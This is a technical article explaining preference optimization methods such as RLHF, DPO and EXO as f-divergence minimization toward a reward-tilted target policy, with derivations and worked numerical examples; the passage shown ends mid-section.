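# Preference Optimization as f-Divergence Minimization Toward the Reward-Tilted Policy

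## The reward-tilted policy and the f-divergence family

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. An annotator, human or machine, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then makes responses like the chosen one more probable relative to responses like the rejected one. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Direct methods train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from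 Human Feedback*, names Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant. He recommends direct methods as the starting point for most practitioners, although reinforcement learning performed slightly better in several comparisons of the two approaches.

RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, whose exact solution is a single probability distribution over responses. This distribution has a short formula but is impractical to sample from exactly, and training amounts to bringing the model closer to it. How close the model is depends on the measure used. The f-divergences are a family of such measures. Each leads to its own training loss, and DPO's loss is one of these.

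### The objective and its optimum

A language model produces a response token by token, and the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy is the model in training, seen as such a distribution. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the fixed model from which training starts, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. Given a reward $r(x,y)$ that scores each response, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

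$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric in $P$ and $Q$. The coefficient $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

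There are two reasons to penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model. First, a reward model is accurate only for text resembling the data it was trained on, so a policy that produces very different text can get high scores for bad responses. The second reason applies even if the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty the best policy gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring response, or splits it among several that tie. They cite reports of such collapse in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, where the text became less fluent and less varied.

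The optimum takes only a few lines to derive. Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's own responses, the objective for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right].$$

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, except that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum repairs this:

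$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so the objective can rise only if the KL term shrinks, and this term reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. This distribution, the reward-tilted target, is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Rafailov and colleagues credit the result to earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's entire run instead of a single response.

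This example uses a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C. The table gives the target for two values of $\beta$, computed from the formula.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | 0.163 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.801 |

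The weights at $\beta=1$ sum to the normalizer, 2.793. The target scores $\log 2.793=1.027$, which is higher than the scores of the obvious alternatives. The reference model has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so it scores 0.7. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\log(1/0.2)=1.609$, so it scores 0.391. Halving $\beta$ strengthens the tilt and raises C's share of the probability from about a half to four fifths. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ in most of their experiments and 0.5 for summarization. With the rewards in the table, $\beta=0.1$ would give C more than 99.99 percent of the probability.

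Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the evidence, and the target is the posterior. This reading distinguishes a bad target, which results when the reward doesn't match what people want, from a failure of training to reach a good target.

It also separates two divergences. The penalty divergence, here the KL between the policy and the reference model, is part of the objective, so replacing it with another penalty would change the target. The matching divergence, here the KL between the policy and the target, measures how far the policy is from the target. Replacing it leaves the target unchanged, and the methods in the f-divergence family differ in which matching divergence they use.

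### From preferences to a loss on pairs

So far the reward has been a given. In practice developers have only comparisons, and they need a model that links the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Each item has a positive latent strength, and the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength. Writing the strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

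where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. A difference in reward is thus a log-odds of winning. In the example, people prefer C to A with probability $\sigma(2)=0.881$, and they prefer C to B, or B to A, with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$.

Preference probabilities well below one are realistic. Korbak and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 68 percent in a summarization project and 72 percent in an instruction-following project. Two annotators who each independently pick the better response with probability 0.8 would agree 68 percent of the time. Yet most datasets contain only hard labels, which record which response won without a probability.

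A conventional reward model is a network that outputs $r$, and developers fit it by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ over the dataset, where $w$ marks the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one. DPO reaches the policy without this intermediate step. Taking logarithms of the formula for the target and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

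The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute for real text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. What remains is a preference probability that contains only the target and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the target's place and fit it by maximum likelihood. Two quantities from this step recur throughout. The margin is

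$$m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

and the model preference probability is $s=\sigma(m)$, the probability that the policy implicitly gives to the chosen response being preferred. The DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\log s=-\log\sigma(m).$$

Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-s)$, so the update is large for pairs the policy ranks incorrectly and small for pairs with a large positive margin.

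At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero, $s$ is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2=0.693$. If the policy in the example reaches the target for $\beta=1$, its log-ratios to the reference model are −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C, which are the original rewards minus $\log Z=1.027$. The margin of C over A is then 2, and $s$ is 0.881, the true preference probability. At $\beta=0.5$ the target is a different distribution and the log-ratios of C and A differ by 4, but multiplying by $\beta$ again gives a margin of 2. The two targets therefore give the same preference probabilities, but the target for $\beta=0.5$ is farther from the reference model.

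The constant shift changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds when any function of the prompt alone is added to the reward. They also prove that if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each class of rewards that differ only by such a shift contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Rewards of this form can therefore represent any Bradley–Terry preferences.

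Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, object that the derivation substitutes $\pi_\theta$ for $\pi^*$ without accounting for what a real network can represent. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, add that it presupposes an optimal policy, which training does not have in its early stages. In one sense the substitution is sound at every step, because any policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so maximum likelihood over policies is just maximum likelihood over rewards. The objection does apply to how the loss treats a policy that is still training or can never quite reach the target, because the derivation identifies only where a perfect learner would end up. That treatment depends on which measure of distance from the target the loss is reducing.

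### The family of f-divergences

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Let $f$ be a convex function on the positive numbers with $f(1)=0$, called the generator. With the policy in the first position and the target in the second,

$$D_f(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)=\sum_y \pi^*(y\mid x)\,f(u),\qquad u=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

A ratio above one means the policy gives a response more probability than the target does, and a ratio below one means less. The average of $u$ under the target is always one, so convexity guarantees that the sum is at least $f(1)=0$. For every generator $f$ that is strictly convex around one, the sum is zero only when the distributions coincide, but the penalty for each kind of misfit depends on the choice of $f$.

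Han and colleagues use the generators below, several of which they took from a table in *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), a paper on training models to generate images. The last column, derived from the definitions, gives the divergence between the reference model and the target in the example at $\beta=1$, which is the gap at the start of training.

| Name | Generator $f(u)$ | What it measures | Starting gap |
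|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | KL(policy ‖ target) | 0.327 |
| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | KL(target ‖ policy) | 0.323 |
| Jeffreys | $(u-1)\log u$ | Sum of the two KLs | 0.650 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$ | Twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.156 |
| Squared Hellinger | $(\sqrt{u}-1)^2$ | Sum of squared differences of square roots | 0.159 |
| Alpha, $\alpha\notin\{0,1\}$ | $\frac{u^{1-\alpha}-(1-\alpha)u-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$ | A family that approaches each KL at one end | 0.318 at $\alpha=0.5$ |

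The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences, one from each distribution to the midpoint between them. Nowozin et al. and Han et al. both include the factor of one half in the definition but omit it from the generator they list, which therefore gives exactly twice the stated divergence. The error doubles the loss but doesn't change where its minimum is.

The scale of each divergence is arbitrary, and the last column shows why raw values from different divergences are not comparable. When the policy is near the target, each divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 f''(1)$ times the target's average of $(u-1)^2$. The value of $f''(1)$ is 1 for both KLs and the alpha family, 2 for Jeffreys, and one half for squared Hellinger and for the Jensen–Shannon generator as printed. The starting gaps already follow this pattern closely. So when the policy can reach the target and is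 close to it, changing the generator mostly changes the step size.

Far from the target, the generators can give very different values. The policy that always answers C has a reverse KL of 0.637 but an infinite forward KL, because it gives A and B zero probability. When an exact fit is impossible, the best fit also depends on the generator. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians, and the best mean was 1.01 under forward KL and 1.58 under reverse KL.

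The alpha generator connects the two KLs. At $\alpha=0$ and at $\alpha=1$ its numerator and denominator both vanish, so the limits come from the ratio of their derivatives with respect to $\alpha$:

$$\frac{-u^{1-\alpha}\log u+u-1}{2\alpha-1}.$$

The generator tends to $u\log u-(u-1)$ as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and to $-\log u+(u-1)$ as $\alpha$ goes to 1. The term $u-1$ averages to zero under the target because both distributions sum to one, so the divergence is reverse KL at $\alpha=0$ and forward KL at $\alpha=1$. The generator's second derivative is $u^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a larger $\alpha$ adds curvature where $u$ is small, that is, where the policy gives a response much less probability than the target does. Many texts write the generator with $u^{\alpha}$ in place of $u^{1-\alpha}$, which makes $\alpha=0$ forward KL and $\alpha=1$ reverse KL.

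### Which KL is "forward"

The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" are inconsistent across this literature. Ji and colleagues, who introduced efficient exact optimization (EXO), say that EXO minimizes the reverse KL and DPO the forward KL. Han and colleagues derive the same two losses but swap the labels.

| Loss | Matching divergence | Name in Ji and colleagues | Name in Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
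| DPO | KL(target ‖ policy) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| EXO | KL(policy ‖ target) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |

The conflict comes from the order of the arguments, not the mathematics. In the table by Nowozin and colleagues, the data distribution comes first and the model second, so the generator $u\log u$ gives KL(data ‖ model), and $-\log u$ is called "reverse KL". Han and colleagues kept those names but put the policy, which is the model, first. Each of these generators then gives the KL in the opposite direction, so the labels no longer match common usage. Han and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their order is unconventional and that their account of how each divergence behaves differs from that of other authors. They are also inconsistent, describing EXO as minimizing the reverse KL in the related-work section and the forward KL in the derivation a few pages later.

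From here on, forward KL means KL(target ‖ policy) and reverse KL means KL(policy ‖ target). Both Ji and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues use the terms this way. Statements from *f-PO* need translating. When Han and colleagues report that results with $\alpha$ near 0 resemble those of "forward KL", they mean KL(policy ‖ target), which is reverse KL here.

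## Preference training as matching a fixed target

For one prompt, the RLHF objective equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$. The first term is constant and equals the best possible score, so every policy falls short of that score by $\beta$ times its reverse KL from the target $\pi^*$. In the example with responses A, B and C, the reference model scores 0.70 and the best possible score is 1.027. The difference is the reference model's reverse KL of 0.327.

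This identity holds however the policy is built, so it also covers a network that can never reach the target. Among the policies such a network can represent, the one with the highest regularized reward also has the lowest reverse KL to the target. A developer who adopts the RLHF objective has therefore already chosen reverse KL as the divergence for matching the target. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book cautions that the equivalence does not cover all reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, because some RLVR runs omit the KL penalty that the equivalence requires.

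If the target is a Bayesian posterior, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret it, then matching it is a form of inference. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), identifies the procedure as variational inference, a standard technique for approximating an intractable posterior with a simpler distribution. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) compared the research traditions of reward maximization and distribution matching, and showed that KL-penalized reinforcement learning belongs to both. When training is treated as a matching problem, the mismatch can also be measured with divergences other than the reverse KL.

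### Other divergences, same target

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, worked out how to train with any f-divergence toward any target whose probabilities a computer can evaluate up to a constant. Differentiating $\sum_y\pi^*f(\pi_\theta/\pi^*)$ with respect to the policy's parameters, and writing $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, gives

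$$\nabla_\theta D_f(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[f'(u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],\qquad u=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

This has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, where the algorithm samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score here is $-f'(u)$, which Go and colleagues call a pseudo-reward. Unlike a normal reward, it changes during training because $u$ depends on the policy. They named the method f-DPG after the distributional policy gradient, an earlier algorithm it generalizes.

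The table gives the pseudo-rewards for the example at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference model and $u$ is 2.79 for A, 1.03 for B and 0.38 for C. Adding a constant to a pseudo-reward does not change the expected gradient, so the KL rows are shifted to equal zero at $u=1$, where the Jensen–Shannon row is already zero. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.

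| Matching divergence | Pseudo-reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Forward KL | $1/u-1$ | −0.64 | −0.03 | 1.65 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{1+1/u}{2}$ | −0.39 | −0.01 | 0.60 |
| Total variation | ½ if $u<1$, −½ if $u>1$ | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The reverse-KL row is the reward minus $\log Z$, so that version of f-DPG is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It is also the only version that does not need $Z$, because $\log Z$ is just an added constant there. For the other versions, Go and colleagues estimate $Z$ from the policy's samples.

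The rows differ most where the policy and the target assign very different probabilities to a response. Under the forward KL, a response that the target favors but the policy almost never produces has a very large pseudo-reward. Because the policy rarely samples such responses, the gradient estimate is noisy. Under the reverse KL, the large values are negative and occur for responses that have almost no probability under the target. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward never drops below $-\log 2$ and grows only logarithmically as the target's probability increases relative to the policy's.

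Go and colleagues tested all four divergences on GPT-2 models. In one task, the reward was the log-probability that a classifier called a text positive, with $\beta=0.1$. The reverse-KL version reached the highest sentiment score and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it failed to reduce the other three divergences. Its texts also had low entropy, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on few alternatives. The other three versions reduced all four divergences, and the Jensen–Shannon version reduced them most. In another task, the model had to include a given word, such as "amazing" or the much rarer "Wikileaks". The forward-KL version performed worst on this task, even when measured by forward KL, which the researchers attribute to its noisy pseudo-rewards. The ordering of the methods on sentiment and entropy held from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, though these models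 are small by current standards.

f-DPG has to generate new text throughout training. Ji and colleagues kept the reverse KL but had EXO learn from a fixed set of responses. They prove that, as the number of responses per prompt grows, its gradient points in the same direction as that of the regularized reward, whatever the policy's architecture.

### Forward KL as weighted fine-tuning

With the forward KL there is an even simpler way to avoid online sampling. The only part of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi_\theta)$ that depends on the policy is $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta]$, the loss of supervised fine-tuning on responses drawn from the target. Nobody can cheaply draw from the target, but responses from the reference model serve just as well if each one counts in proportion to how much the target favors it:

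$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

In the example, the weights are 0.358 for A, 0.973 for B and 2.645 for C. A hundred responses from the reference model contain on average 50 As, 30 Bs and 20 Cs. Multiplying these counts by the weights gives 17.9, 29.2 and 52.9, which are the target's percentages.

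In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR) on this equation. They stress that an exponential weight is always positive. A loss that gives rejected responses negative weights can fall without bound as those responses become less probable. They report an average gain of 7.16 percent over DPO in helpfulness and harmlessness.

The VAR experiments depart from the equation in two ways. They train on an existing preference dataset instead of samples from the reference model, and they estimate $Z(x)$ by averaging $e^{r/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over all the responses in a batch, including those written for other prompts. The extra factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would be correct if the responses were drawn uniformly from all possible text, as the method assumes. But a response written for another prompt has almost no probability under this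 one. If a batch holds one response per prompt, each response's own term therefore dominates the average, and its reward largely cancels out of its weight. The reported gain is thus weak evidence about the exact forward-KL objective.

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighted fine-tuning on responses from a distribution $q$, with weights $w$, is forward-KL matching to the distribution proportional to $q\,w$. The source of the responses therefore matters, because this distribution is the reward-tilted target only if $w$ is proportional to $\pi^*/q$. Suppose the dataset in the example held A, B and C in equal numbers and a developer kept the weights above. The model would then move toward probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which is the target for a uniform reference model.

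Changing the weights has a similar effect. If responses are sampled from the reference model and weighted by the raw reward, the implied target gives A probability 0 and the other two responses 0.43 and 0.57. By the identity, a policy that matches this target falls short of the attainable objective value of 1.027 by $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the target to $\pi^*$, which is 0.21. Neither more data nor better optimization closes this gap.

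Shu and colleagues also quantify the loss from responses that the sample misses. If the stored responses cover a share $\pi^*(S)$ of the target's probability, the best policy confined to them loses $\beta\log(1/\pi^*(S))$. In the example, two draws from the reference model miss C with probability 0.64, and missing it causes a loss of 0.753. Extra passes over the same data do not reduce this loss. They propose sampling again from the trained model and using it as the next reference, which brings back some of the burden of online training and also changes the target. Two exact rounds at $\beta=1$ end at the target for $\beta=0.5$ because they apply the exponential tilt twice.

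Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves the same equivalence between reward-weighted fine-tuning and forward-KL projection, but only for the target, which practical algorithms may not reach. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, methods that used reward information at the same level of detail made nearly identical updates when the samples covered the target well, but different updates when coverage was poor.

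### When the direction of the KL matters

If the policy can represent the target exactly, perfect training produces the same policy under any of these divergences, because they all have their minimum at the target. Otherwise, the best achievable policy can depend on the divergence, because each one measures the mismatch with the target differently.

The usual illustration fits one Gaussian to a target made of two, with equal weight, means of −3 and 3 and unit variance. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the part of the forward KL that depends on the fit is

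$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[(y-\mu)^2]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

It is smallest when the fit matches the target's mean, 0, and variance, $1+3^2=10$. The fitted density then peaks at zero, where it is about 28 times the target density.

Reverse KL has no such closed form here, but a Gaussian close to one of the two peaks achieves a low divergence of about $\log 2$, since the target near that peak is half as dense as the fit. Leaving out the other peak adds nothing to the divergence, because reverse KL averages only over the policy's own samples.

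| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Such peaks are called modes, and this picture is the origin of the labels "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" or "mean-seeking" for forward KL. Responses do not lie on a line, so the mean of two good answers is not itself an answer. In a closer analogue, the target gives probability one half each to "red red" and "blue blue", and the policy must choose each word without seeing the other. Minimizing the forward KL makes each word red half the time, so half of the answers are mixtures that the target never produces. The reverse KL is infinite for any policy that ever mixes, so the policy that minimizes it always gives the same one of the two answers.

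A real language model conditions its second word on the first, so it could represent that target perfectly. Ji and colleagues nonetheless expect language models to fall short of the reward-tilted target. A language model must assign each token a probability before the rest of the response exists, whereas the reward model scores the finished text. The target's probability for the next token is the reference model's probability multiplied by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's completions after that token, and divided by the same average before it. This probability can be very hard to compute. If the reward goes to any response that states a factor of a large number, checking a response takes one division, but getting the first digit right requires finding a factor. Ji and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that models which generate token by token cannot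 capture every distribution defined by scoring whole sequences.

That proof establishes that hard targets exist, but not how far a large model ends up from the target for an ordinary reward, such as helpfulness. Ji and colleagues plot the EXO and DPO policies against the target for a movie-review prompt, using 256 samples. EXO's policy follows the target closely among the responses most probable under the fine-tuned model, while DPO's gives too much probability to the rare ones. This fits their account, but the plot covers only one prompt, and both policies learned from pairs with hard labels, so the direction of the KL was not the only possible cause.

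Go and colleagues tested this more directly by using pretrained models with the same architecture for the policy and the target, so that an exact match was possible. The reverse-KL policy lost much of its entropy early in training, then recovered and covered the rest of the target. The forward-KL policy still lagged. So even when the policy can match the target exactly, the choice of divergence affects how it gets there, and most training stops before it does.

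The forward KL is "mass-covering" only with respect to the distribution that supplies the data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model that already has correct components for old and new behavior and has to learn only the weight $w$ on the old one. Fine-tuning on new data alone is forward-KL matching to the new component. If the two components do not overlap, the loss is $-\log(1-w)$, which is lowest at $w=0$, so the model loses the old behavior. Reverse-KL matching to a target that contains both components keeps both. These results are the opposite of what the labels "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" suggest, because the two methods have different targets. If a fraction of the fine-tuning data is old, forward-KL matching sets $w$ to exactly that fraction.

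### How concentrated the target is

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning, and researchers often blame the mode-seeking reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the problem to the reverse KL in RLVR and proposes an approximate forward KL to address it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that researchers have focused on the reverse KL and neglected other f-divergences that could preserve diversity.

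GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, looked at the target first. The normalizer cancels in the ratio of two of its probabilities, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues describe $\beta=0.001$ as a common setting. At that value, if two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target makes the better one $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times as probable as the other. A policy that matched this target perfectly would almost never give the worse response, whichever divergence was used to train it.

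When two responses have equal rewards, as when a program awards 1 to every correct answer, the second term vanishes and the target keeps the reference model's ratio for any $\beta$, so a correct but unusual solution never gains on a correct and common one. When the rewards differ, which response is more probable can depend on $\beta$. In the example, A and C are equally probable under the target at $\beta=2/\log 2.5\approx 2.18$. Above that value A is more probable, even though it has the lowest reward, and below it C is more probable.

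To test the argument, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one run ended with a single answer, in most cases 1, which was more probable under the base model. They then adjusted the rewards so that the target gave 1 and 2 equal probability. Their method, MARA, picks one good response as an anchor and raises the reward of each rarer good response by $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the anchor's base-model probability to that response's. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The penalty was still a KL and the matching divergence was still the reverse KL, so the change in the target must account for the difference.

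The untreated runs are less clear evidence. When rewards are equal, the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that ends with only 2s has not reached its target. Something in training must have contributed to the collapse, perhaps chance variation in which answers the model sampled and reinforced.

MARA's gains were smaller on open-ended chat. With the usual reverse-KL penalty, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA scored 1.45 on a reward model it had not trained against, compared with 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard reinforcement-learning methods (standard errors were about 0.1). It averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.96 and 3.88, but this difference was well within the error. *SAGE* (2026) also changes the policy's target, by reshaping the reference distribution in the penalty, and its results on mathematical reasoning improved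 both for single attempts and for the best of several.

GX-Chen and colleagues refute the claim that a policy must lose diversity because its objective is a reverse KL. They also show that changing the matching divergence cannot restore variety that the target lacks. They do not show that the direction of the KL is irrelevant, and they accept the textbook account for policies too restricted to fit the target. In a sentiment experiment by Go and colleagues, which held the target fixed and changed only the divergence, the reverse-KL policy was less diverse. The abstract of the published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), is more careful than that of the first version and describes the regularizer's role as "more nuanced" than the two labels imply. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, the target probably determines almost all of the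 policy's diversity. At 0.1 or above, with rewards that differ little, the target has more variety to lose, so the choice of divergence can matter more.

### Three places for an f-divergence

Papers with similar names use the function $f$ in different parts of the problem. In f-DPG, EXO and f-PO, $f$ defines the divergence minimized to match the policy to the target, without changing the target.

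In other methods, such as f-DPO and chi-squared preference optimization, $f$ defines the penalty divergence, so the target changes with $f$. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy under a forward-KL penalty is $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\Lambda-r)$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example at $\beta=1$, this gives 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57 for A, B and C, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 under the usual target. They also prove that maximizing reward under this penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so a forward-KL penalty does not guarantee mass-covering behavior.

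The remaining use of $f$ is to measure how far apart the chosen and rejected responses are. The training objective is then to increase this divergence, and the loss need not include a reward-tilted target.

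## From whole distributions to preference pairs

An f-divergence between the policy and the reward-tilted target is a sum over every possible response, and the target depends on each response's reward. A preference dataset usually supplies only pairs of responses with hard labels. To use such data, Ji and colleagues (EXO) and Han and colleagues (f-PO) take almost the same four steps. They temper the policy, estimate the divergence from $K$ sampled responses, set $K$ to two, and replace the rewards with hard labels. Their theorems cover the first two steps with unlimited $K$, but the losses they use on preference data rely on all four.

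### Tempering the policy

In DPO, $\beta$ multiplies the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model. Han and colleagues get the same quantity into their loss by comparing two altered distributions:

$$\hat\pi_\theta\propto\pi_\theta^{\,\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\beta},\qquad \hat\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}.$$

For $\beta$ below one, the tempered policy $\hat\pi_\theta$ lies between the reference model and the policy. Its log-ratio to the reference model is $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio, up to a constant. The tempered target $\hat\pi^*$ is the reward-tilted target for $\beta=1$, whatever $\beta$ the developer chose. If the tempered policy equals the tempered target, then $\pi_\theta^{\,\beta}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta}\,e^{r}$. Raising both sides to the power $1/\beta$ gives the original target, $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so tempering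 doesn't change the optimum.

But away from the optimum, the tempered divergence is a different function of the policy. The table shows this for the example with responses A, B and C at $\beta=0.5$.

| Policy | KL(policy ‖ target) | KL(tempered policy ‖ tempered target) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.213 | 0.327 |
| Always answers C | 0.222 | 0.637 |

The regularized reward is 0.700 for the reference model and 1.195 for the policy that always answers C, so it ranks the two policies in the same order as the middle column. The tempered divergence ranks them in the opposite order.

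Ji and colleagues use a more general form, $\beta=\beta_\pi\beta_r$, where $\beta_\pi$ tempers the policy and $\beta_r$ divides the reward. EXO's gradient follows that of the ordinary regularized reward only when $\beta_\pi=1$ (no tempering). Their experiments on pairs set $\beta_\pi$ to 0.1 or 0.5. In a dialogue test with rewards from a reward model, they fixed $\beta$ at 0.05 and varied $\beta_\pi$. With GPT-4 as the judge, EXO's responses beat the dataset's chosen ones 57.5, 59.5, 60.0 and 52.0 percent of the time at $\beta_\pi$ of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. All four settings share an optimum, so any real difference must come from how training approaches it. The test used only 100 prompts, so much of the spread could be chance.

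### Sampling K responses

Both tempered distributions have normalizers that nobody can compute. The remedy is to draw $K$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$ from the reference model and normalize over those alone. Writing $g_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$ for the implicit reward of response $i$ and $r_i$ for its actual reward, the two sets of weights are

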